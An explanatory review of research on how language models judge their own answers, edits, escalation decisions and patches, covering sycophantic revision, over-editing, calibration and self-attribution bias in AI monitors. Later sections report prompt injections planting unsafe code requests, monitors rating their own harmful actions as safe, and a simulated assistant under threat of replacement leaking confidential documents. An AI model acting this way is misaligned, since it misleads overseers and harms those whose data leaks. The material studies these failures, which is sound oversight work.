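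If the filter scores every revision, its AUROC is the chance that a random harmful revision scores above a random beneficial one. Harmful revisions replace right first answers and beneficial ones replace wrong first answers, so this is also the chance that a random right first answer scores above a random wrong one. The filter is therefore exactly as good at catching harmful revisions as it is at detecting which of the revised answers were originally right.

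In one of Hu's runs, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It was then shown that three peers had chosen the reverse, and it switched to their answer. A filter could block that switch only by identifying the first answer as correct, which would require solving the original problem.

Hu then measured how well the available signals detect right answers, which included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its options, and its internal activations. Across six model families, the best signal reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. A larger model didn't help much. On ARC, a set of science questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.89 at 7B and 0.81 at 72B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was 0.68 at 7B and 0.67 at 72B.

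The results below 7B are less clear, because one of the paper's tables lists the 1.5B model at about chance and another lists it at 0.72 to 0.73. In the Qwen3.5 study, a classifier used internal activity to predict whether the model's answers were right. Its AUROC rose from 0.58 at 0.8B to 0.79 at 4B and was the same at 9B. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones improves up to a few billion parameters and then levels off, at least on questions like these.

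The equivalence holds by definition, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests, partly because Hu's "beneficial" revisions include changes from one wrong answer to another. Those changes are also unnecessary, and a filter can catch them only by judging both the old answer and the new one.

The measured limit also depends on what information the filter has. Hu's peers supplied votes, sometimes with a confidence figure, but no arguments. In the Qwen3.5 study, critiques with real content helped the 9B model reach a *d*′ of 1.79, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. The comparison is loose because Hu's filter figures cover only answers that the model changed, but it suggests that better evidence can raise the limit. Hu agrees and recommends adding information before a revision instead of filtering afterwards, but a filter can also get new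 information after the revision by running a test.

The figures from 0.64 to 0.89 are lower bounds, since a better scoring rule might extract more from the same signals. Hu's strongest evidence against this comes from steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Hu used the direction that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. At moderate strengths, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

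At the strongest setting, however, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful revision rate fell from 96% to about 34%, while its beneficial revision rate fell only from 98% to about 68%. Hu rejects this setting as a way to limit harmful revisions because it also prevents useful ones, but balanced accuracy rose from 51% to about 67%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no similar effect, so the result may be specific to Qwen2.5-3B.

An imperfect filter isn't always better than blocking every revision. In one set of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B, 333 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Blocking all 452 would have kept those 333 right answers and prevented at most 119 corrections. Hu arranged for the peers to disagree with the model, so the mix would differ in ordinary use. Still, the more often a model is right at first, the stronger the case for leaving its answers alone.

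An oversight gate that requires a model to decide whether a change is needed has the same limit, because the model's decision depends on how well it can judge the existing version.

### The reasons models give

Models can usually give a reason for a harmful change. Hu and Qu asked models to justify the wrong answers they had switched to, and GPT-4o-mini then sorted 3,578 of these justifications from runs with and without a named speaker. In the runs without a named speaker, the models argued from the content of the question in 95.0% of the justifications. In another 2.9% they appealed to people or a consensus that the prompt had never mentioned, and they acknowledged having reconsidered in only 1.4%. The inserted lines must have caused most of these changes, because a plain request to double-check produced less than a sixth as many.

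The sorting is only moderately reliable, with a kappa of 0.65 against a human coder on 60 examples. The models had also been told to justify their answers, so it isn't surprising that they did. For a gate, it would be more useful to know whether the reasons for harmful changes differ from the reasons for useful ones.

Hu tested this by training a simple classifier on the words that Qwen2.5-7B used to explain the same 452 revisions. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. A classifier that counts words can't follow an argument, so a capable reader might do better, but that reader would need to know enough to answer the original question.

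In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied the difference between recognising a flaw and explaining it. They trained five models of increasing capability to write answers, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and name the flaw. On most tasks the more capable models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. They were also better at improving their answers, whereas small models made no progress. But the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly narrow as capability increased, which suggests that even large models recognised some flaws they didn't put into words.

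Their setup used a separate yes-or-no question to establish whether there was anything to criticise, because models asked for a critique had to name a flaw even if the answer was perfect. A gate that requires only a justification has a similar problem, because the model will usually supply one whether or not the change was needed.

### Code that the task didn't need

A brief search found no study that gives models of different sizes the same changes, known to be unnecessary, and counts how often each model justifies them. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that reviewed their own patches.

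In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they treated the block as possibly unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, one of their two benchmarks, they still counted such a block as needed if undoing it moved the program's behaviour away from that of the human developer's patch.

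They also asked 17 of the models to justify every block of their own SWE-bench Verified patches and drop any they couldn't justify. The models dropped 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and 65.7% of the blocks they dropped were unneeded. These figures imply that they kept about 96% of the needed blocks, for a balanced accuracy of about 66%. The review therefore worked better than the weak gate in the invented example of 1,000 changes, but much worse than the strong one. It raised the share of needed blocks in the patches from about 83% to 88%.

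Each model reviewed its own code, so the blocks differed between models and the pooled result can't show whether larger models reviewed their work better. It does show that current models keep most of their unneeded code when asked to justify it. But the standard for "unneeded" is debatable. Judged by the tests alone, agents left slightly less unneeded code than human developers. The extra check reversed that result, but it was bound to favour the developers because it used their patches as the standard. Human reviewers have not yet confirmed which blocks they would remove.

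More capable models didn't write patches with less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of tasks a model solved and the share of its code needed to pass the tests (−0.10, where 0 is no correlation and −1 is a perfect inverse one). On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so when models solved more tasks, a larger share of their code tended to be unneeded. Adjusting for which tasks each model had solved weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.52.

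A controlled experiment on smaller pieces of code also found no steady benefit from size. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working functions, so they knew the smallest correct repair. They then measured how much more of the function a model changed than that repair required. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5B to 32B, larger ones generally fixed more bugs, but the excess change in their successful repairs didn't fall steadily. It rose from 0.108 at 14B to 0.127 at 32B. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to a function that needed a one-line correction. Because every function contained a real bug, the experiment didn't test whether a model would leave good code alone.

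Much of this over-editing seems to happen because models often don't keep repairs small unless instructed to, even though they can. When Zhu and colleagues asked frontier models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, also helped. A model trained this way had an excess of only 0.050 on kinds of bug it hadn't seen in training.

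## Models that decide whether to act or ask a human

An agent that is uncertain whether an edit is needed can leave the decision to a person. To do this well, it has to detect its uncertainty and judge how much uncertainty justifies an interruption. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies both abilities in eight models, starting from a rule that weighs the harm from a mistake against the use of a person's time.

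### When asking is cheaper than acting

Suppose an agent's prediction is right with probability *p*. If the agent acts on it, there is a 1 − *p* chance of an error, which costs *E*. If the agent asks, a person spends time on the case, which costs *H* whether or not the prediction was right. Acting correctly costs nothing. So acting is the cheaper choice, on average, when

(1 − *p*)*E* ≤ *H*,

which rearranges to

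*p* ≥ 1 − *H*/*E*.

The confidence an agent needs before acting depends only on how bad an error is relative to asking a human. If an error is twice as bad as asking, the agent should act when it is at least 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if an error is four times as bad, 90% if it is ten times as bad, and 98% if it is fifty times as bad.

The agent doesn't know *p*, though, so it has to use its own estimate. Suppose asking a person counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, and that the agent is right 65% of the time on some kind of case but estimates 80%. It expects a loss of 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 from acting, which is less than the loss from asking, so it acts. The true expected loss is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4. Over 100 such cases, the agent makes 35 errors for a total loss of 140, while asking a person every time would have kept the loss to 100.

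This agent overrates itself by 15 percentage points. If it does so in every case, it behaves exactly like an agent that rates itself accurately and has a threshold of 60%. Someone who knows only that the agent acts too often can't tell whether its self-estimate is too high or its threshold too low, and the two faults need different fixes.

The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead assumes that whoever receives the question is right with probability *q*, so the threshold for a finished piece of work becomes *q* − *H*/*E*. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. With the same ratio, if *q* fell to 0.2, the lowest value in Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer, the threshold would be below zero and asking would never be worthwhile.

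Setting the threshold requires estimates of what review and errors cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review as the reviewers' hours multiplied by their pay, and the cost of an error as the expected loss from customers who leave because of it. Review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so an agent should ask a human only when its chance of being right is below 36%. With that threshold, it should never ask about a yes-or-no question, because even a coin flip is right half the time.

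### How much certainty each model wanted

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real decisions, so each case had a known outcome. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a fifth dataset, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, as a secondary check.

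Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it could see that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate it to a human.

Most runs also included a signal, a sentence about how predictable such cases are. One example was that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, a pattern identified using a decision tree (a set of if-then rules learned from the data). Because the prompt stated the accuracy, the model did not have to estimate it, and the experimenters could see how much certainty it required before acting. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as that model's implicit threshold.

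The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would make it the right one.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
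| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |

Every model escalated less as the accuracy rose. But by the fitted line, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would still escalate more than half their cases if they were certain to be right.

The prompts in these runs didn't say how bad a wrong action or an unnecessary question would be, so most of these thresholds would suit some job. But a developer couldn't have guessed them. Someone who upgraded from GPT-5-nano to the larger GPT-5-mini would go from an agent that asks about most things to one that acts when its chance of being right is little better than 50%. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious.

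These pairs don't isolate the effect of size. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B belong to different generations, and the larger Qwen model uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time, while the smaller one uses all 9 billion. Still, the threshold changes with size in opposite directions in the two families, so developers can't rely on size to predict the thresholds of the models they can choose from.

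### Inferring what a model expects of itself

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's assessment of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and measuring how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases both when the prompt puts the accuracy at 85% and when the prompt gives no figure, they infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 85%.

They compared this inferred figure with the model's actual accuracy for 304 pairs of a model and a condition, where a condition is a group of similar cases, such as applicants with high credit scores. The model was overconfident in 201 pairs (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident in 75 to 92% of their conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly underconfident. As with the thresholds, a larger model in the same family could err in either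 direction.

Averages hide much of the error in models' self-estimates. GPT-5-mini's inferred self-estimate was 80% overall, close to its accuracy of 78%, but across conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A developer could correct a constant bias by moving the threshold by the same amount, but no single adjustment would work for GPT-5-mini.

The inference is indirect, and it holds only if low confidence caused every unexplained escalation. A model may instead escalate loan decisions because its training made it cautious about lending. The results for the self-driving car dilemmas suggest that this happens. The models escalated 68 to 100% of those cases, and the signal made little difference for most models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as the models recognizing that such dilemmas have no right answer, but trained caution about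 moral questions would produce the same numbers.

The inferred self-estimates can also be noisy. If a model's escalation rate barely responds to the stated accuracy, a small random change in the rate produces a large change in the inferred self-estimate. Several models' rates also rose and fell instead of declining steadily. The figure of 201 out of 304 is good evidence that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in these models, but the size of any one gap is less reliable.

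The method also works on groups of cases, so it can show that a model overestimates its performance on toxic comments in general, but not whether it escalates the particular comments it got wrong.

### Prompting and training for the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a threshold of 75%, which is correct when an error is four times as bad as asking. They added a sentence stating this ratio, let the model reason longer before answering, or did both. The signal stayed in the prompt throughout. The table shows the share of cases in which the model made the better choice under that ratio.

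| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row doesn't really show a failure, since no model can find the right threshold without knowing the costs. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. Adding only the cost sentence changed almost nothing, although Qwen then had both numbers the rule requires. It used them only when it also had room to reason, which suggests it had lacked a procedure for applying them. GPT-5-mini improved with each change separately, perhaps because even its lowest setting leaves some reasoning switched on. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their figures are less precise.

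Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, worked far better. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked answers that all followed the same steps: copy the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. After training on three of the datasets, the model made the cheaper choice 100% of the time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and cost wording, including all three for the film ratings, which were not in its training data. In the remaining combination, hotel bookings with costs in dollars, it did so 98.3% of the time. The paper attributes this to a boundary case in which acting and asking cost the same.

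When the experimenters removed the signal, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model followed the same steps and got the arithmetic right, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates the model's ability to decide when to act and when to ask. The test used six cost ratios from 2 to 50. Any accuracy between 75% and 85% leads to acting at ratios of 2 and 4 and to asking at 8 or more, regardless of the case. A program that never read the case could have followed the same policy and scored about as well, because the right choice hardly depends on the case at extreme ratios. It does depend on the case at a ratio of 4, where the model scored between 48% and 68%.

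The fine-tuned model learned to apply the cost rule to a number in its prompt, even on new subjects, but it did not learn how likely it was to be right. The model is therefore little help to a developer who lacks a reliable accuracy figure for each case, because it makes one up. A developer who already has that figure could do the comparison in one line of code.

### Passing a question to a teammate

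To test self-knowledge more directly, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts experiments in which animals show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial. Ackerman did not ask models how confident they were, because a model trained on millions of human statements of doubt can produce a convincing one whether or not it reflects anything inside the model.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. Passing carries no penalty, so *H* is zero, and a mistake counts the same whoever makes it. Under the version of the cost rule with a fallible reviewer, the model should therefore delegate whenever it is less likely than the teammate to be right.

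Ackerman had already tested the models alone on the same questions, and could therefore check whether they delegated the ones they tended to get wrong. A model could also delegate these questions based on signs that they are hard, such as their length or field, so the analysis controlled for such signs and measured the partial correlation between being right and choosing to answer.

Many of the models showed a real effect, and it was stronger in newer ones, with a statistically significant trend on three of the four question sets. But the highest correlation for any model on any set was 0.3. Ackerman also used a more sensitive measure, which compares the model's choice with how evenly it had spread its probability over the possible answers. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on that measure.

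The models' limited ability to assess their own accuracy rarely improved the result. A model that could not assess its accuracy on individual questions could still match the better of the two players by always answering or always delegating. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that baseline, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets, and most models fell well short of it.

Part of the reason was that OpenAI's models had a fixed preference against delegating, even to teammates who did better than they did. Models also misread the surface cues. For example, several delegated factual questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Models misread nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation in this way.

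Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Newer and larger models again did better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models that did well here weren't the ones that delegated well, so the ability to estimate one's chance of being right appears to be separate from the ability to predict one's answer.

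The trend towards better self-knowledge is consistent with the erratic thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*, because a model may get better at telling its strong answers from its weak ones while becoming generally more or less willing to ask a human.

Results from coding conflict with the trend more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. All the models overestimated their success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Claude models did improve with capability, though most of them had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

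In a follow-up, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 if the model solved a task and charged $1 if it failed. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Because the possible gain and loss were equal, a model that cared only about expected profit should have accepted a contract whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The models chose reasonably given their own estimates, but they lost money because those estimates were too high.

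"Reasonably" is a generous standard, because it allows each model its own degree of risk aversion. For example, after a few contracts Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half, the ideal level, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, and its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. In effect, it had raised its threshold for accepting contracts to make up for its overconfidence, without getting better at picking them. This is still useful for a gate, because experience of failure can make an agent ask more often even if it never learns which cases to ask about.

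### Confidence as a cut-off

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence as a number and refer every case below a fixed threshold to a human. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected such numbers for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that often require changes to several files. After one agent had written a patch, another agent built on the same model explored the repository and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

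| Model | Average confidence | Patches that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A gate that merged every patch rated 70% or higher would have let through 72% of the failed ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks, and the interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70. Still, none of the three models separates working patches from failed ones well enough to be much use in a gate.

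Kaddour and colleagues also show why better calibration wouldn't fix the gate. They remapped GPT-5.2-Codex's scores to match its actual success rate, which cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but left the scores in the same order. Most of the new scores would also have to be fairly close to 35%, so if an error counted as four times as bad as asking a person, the gate would send nearly every patch to a person.

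The usefulness of a model's stated confidence seems to depend on the type of task. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question-answering but of little value on SWE-bench Verified. Two models and four benchmarks are too few to establish the size of the difference, but its direction agrees with the results from SWE-bench Pro. The difference is also plausible, because a multiple-choice question includes everything relevant except the knowledge needed to answer it, while a patch can fail because of code the model never opened.

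For questions with short answers, a developer can judge more reliably whether a model is right by asking it more than once. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with self-consistency, which is how often repeated attempts give the same answer. Across three reasoning models and 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities, stated confidence was the better guide with few attempts. Most of the improvement came from combining the two measures, which helped with as few as two attempts. Agreement is harder to measure between code patches, because two correct patches may have almost no lines in common.

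### Looking before acting

An agent that is unsure can also look for more evidence before it acts. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave models the role of someone about to launch an AI system, such as a hospital's triage assistant. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored 0. Before launching, the model could inspect a safety report, which usually deducted between 0 and 60 points from its score.

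The value of inspecting the report can be calculated in the same way as before. Suppose any problem in the report would make the launch fail, and a model that found one would halt. Each problem found then saves 150 points, so inspecting is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. At a probability of 10%, that is 15 points, which justifies a deduction of 10 points for the report but not one of 30. At 70%, it is 105 points, which justifies any of the deductions.

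Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's o3 in 48%. The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect: o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the problem was negligible and 89% when it was high. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's inspection rate by more than 21 points. Tafveez contrasts this weak effect with the models' explanations, in nearly all of which they weigh expected costs and benefits.

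A change of that size may be closer to reasonable than it looks. A higher chance of a problem is a reason to inspect only if the problem would be serious enough to stop the launch. If problems at the top two of the four severity levels are that serious, a model that followed the calculation exactly would raise its inspection rate by about 20 percentage points across the benchmark's mix of prices. GPT-5.5's rate rose by 14 points, o3's by 13 and Sonnet's by 21.

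Opus inspected most often but was the least likely to halt after inspecting. It halted in 53% of the cases it inspected, compared with 74% for Sonnet. Some of that difference reflects good judgment, since Opus usually went ahead when the problem was negligible, and both Claude models halted every time they should have.

The wording of the offer also affected some decisions. One version of the prompt offered old project records that might or might not contain something relevant, and another mentioned that a named safety report might be among the records. Over the whole benchmark, the decision was the same under both versions in 74 to 97% of matched scenarios. Tafveez then took 25 cases per model in which the model had skipped the vaguer offer, and substituted the one that named a report. Between 48% and 80% of the decisions changed to inspecting, depending on the model.

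Tafveez chose these cases because the vaguer wording had already led to less inspection, so the flip rates describe decisions near the borderline and don't measure how common such decisions are. Random variation between runs could explain some of the flips, but probably not most. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem in another set of skipped cases, o3 changed only 9% of its decisions.

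The models' explanations acknowledged the new wording in only 20 to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the method of counting. A reviewer who relied on these explanations would often have missed wording that changed the decision. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases.

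## Models that rate their own patches and actions

In Tafveez's experiment, a small change in how the prompt described some records could change a model's decision. A model's judgment of a piece of work can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models the same patches and actions in different positions. The models often rated the work as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that they had produced it. This self-attribution bias could affect any gate that asks an agent, at the end of a job, whether its work is correct.

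### One patch, three formats

A conversation with a model alternates between user turns, which contain instructions and material, and assistant turns, which contain the model's replies. Khullar and colleagues varied whether the work appeared in a user turn or an assistant turn.

In a hypothetical case, a shop's software crashes on prices such as "1,200". According to the bug report, some suppliers write three and a half euros as "3,50". A patch that deletes every comma before converting the text to a number fixes "1,200" but turns "3,50" into 350. Anyone who reads the bug report and the patch together can spot the mistake.

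| Format | Where the patch appears | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's message, in a new conversation | Rate "a proposed code patch" |
| Same turn | In the model's own reply | Write a patch, then rate "your patch" in the same reply |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier reply | Rate "the above patch" |

All three formats use the same scale, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (fully correct). The patch stays the same, so the quality or style of the code can't explain a change in its rating.

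That separates this bias from self-preference, in which a model favours its own answer over someone else's. A model that votes for its own wrong answer may be unable to solve the problem, and might have voted for a similar wrong answer from anyone. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controlled for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the model had produced the work itself (on-policy) or another author had (off-policy). In off-policy runs, the experimenters could still place the work in an assistant turn as if the model had written it. They count ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but list eleven.

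### Ratings of right and wrong patches

The main test of correctness used SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software. Each model received an issue with the relevant files and wrote a patch in one attempt. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common enough to study. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The table shows the AUROC of the ratings.

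| Judge and patches | Baseline | Same turn | Previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 rating its own patches | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches | not reported | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 separated right patches from wrong ones almost perfectly in the baseline, but less well when the patch was in its own turn. This was mostly because its ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones.

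The published text is inconsistent about which model was the judge. According to one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in all the figures that compare on-policy with off-policy rating, but according to the caption of the corresponding plot, GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy runs and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the off-policy runs. The caption is probably right, because GPT-5 wrote all the code in the plot and an on-policy judge has to be the model that wrote the code.

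If so, the two rows of the table differ in both judge and authorship, and comparing 0.89 with the 0.99 below it can't separate their effects. The first row is cleaner evidence because GPT-5 judges the same patches throughout and only the format changes. The 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same-turn format is the least certain figure, because Khullar and colleagues write elsewhere that they present no same-turn results for off-policy data.

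A larger comparison, in which the models rated one another's patches as well as their own, gives better evidence that authorship matters. The gap between the baseline and the previous-turn format was largest when the judge had written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. If the format had simply made every judge more generous, the gap would have been similar no matter which model wrote the patch.

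The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. Kaddour and colleagues obtained 0.51 to 0.58 when separate agents judged patches for the harder SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so some models may remember the right fix from training. A reader commenting on the post that accompanied the paper, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's, and asked whether models might just be poor judges in this test. These doubts are more about the level of the ratings than the effect of the format, but they are a reason not to expect 0.99 from a fresh review of ordinary code.

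### A cut-off chosen on other models' work

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of patches, because they can label it once and reuse it. Most of these collections are off-policy, meaning that the monitor didn't write the patches. If the monitor will later judge its own patches, presented in an assistant turn, the test omits the condition that makes it lenient.

Suppose a monitor's ratings of wrong patches and of right patches each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two averages are *d* points apart, then

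AUROC = Φ(*d* / (1.5√2)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Averages of 3 for wrong patches and 8 for right ones give an AUROC of 0.99. If the average for wrong patches rises to 5.4 when the monitor judges its own work, the AUROC falls to 0.89. These averages are invented, but they reproduce the two values reported for GPT-5. A developer who saw only the first set of ratings might approve every patch rated 6 or higher.

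| | Other models' patches | The monitor's own patches |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong patches | 3 | 5.4 |
| Average rating of right patches | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong patches approved | 2% | 34% |
| Right patches approved | 91% | 91% |

The gate would let through about 15 times as many wrong patches as the developer expected. Raising the cut-off to 8.4 would bring the share of wrong patches it approves back to 2%, but it would then approve only 39% of the right ones. A higher cut-off can't fully correct this bias, because the ratings of wrong patches rise more than those of right ones.

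A realistic test would therefore have the model write new patches and rate them in the format the gate will use. This takes more work, because someone has to determine whether each new patch is correct, and do so again whenever the model changes.

### Unsafe patches and leaked documents

To test safety, Khullar and colleagues planted in SWE-bench code comments that looked like a maintainer's requests for something dangerous, such as an insecure way of running shell commands. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads in order to steer the model. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment, then had the model rate the patch's security risk or recommend whether to approve it.

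In one setting, self-attribution made approval of an unsafe patch five times as likely. How alarming that is depends on the baseline, since a rise from 2% to 10% would be much less alarming than one from 15% to 75%. All the patches in this set were unsafe, so the result covers only one of the two rates that make up balanced accuracy and doesn't show whether approval of safe patches rose by the same factor.

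In a simulated office, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Equally large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a forerunner of the study, found a smaller average effect in a simpler case. Models that the experimenters had forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

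For simulated computer use, Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. A model that disowns a harmful action has in a sense recognised the harm, so the remaining cases may exaggerate how lenient the models are.

The bias is also less uniform than the coding results suggest. It appeared in 200 computer-use scenarios where the experimenters had written the actions, so off-policy tests can detect it. But in another off-policy test, on the harmfulness of essays, average ratings became more favourable for only three of the ten models, with the largest shift, 0.74 points, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other seven became harsher on average, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. This seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the paper that essay ratings shifted more often in the models' own favour.

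### Labels and longer reasoning

Telling the model that somebody else wrote the patch may do little to prevent the bias. Khullar and colleagues tested several labels in the baseline format, including statements that the model itself or another model had written the patch. Each model's average ratings under these labels were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, even if the prompt didn't mention authorship.

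Telling a model to treat the patch as someone else's work may do little while the patch remains in an assistant turn. The experiment didn't test this combination directly, because all the labels were in the baseline format. Some methods for training models to report honestly also ask for the report in a later turn of the same conversation, where this bias could affect the answer.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the extra text made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

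Khullar and colleagues used short tasks with simple prompts. They did not study agents that work through many turns, or long sessions in which software condenses the earlier conversation to save space. They could examine only a few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action on its own. The bias could be stronger or weaker in long agent runs than in these tests.

### Authors who accept corrections

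If models defend their own work, we should expect them to also reject good corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using writing tasks whose rules a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. They paired each draft that broke a rule with one small edit. The program confirmed that the edit fixed a broken rule without breaking any other.

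The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new one. Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the writers rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and the fresh judges rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models resisted corrections to their own drafts.

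In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, authors seemed slightly harsher than fresh judges on fixes to their own work. Only the author ever rejected the fix in six drafts, and only the fresh judge did in four. The larger study didn't reproduce this difference.

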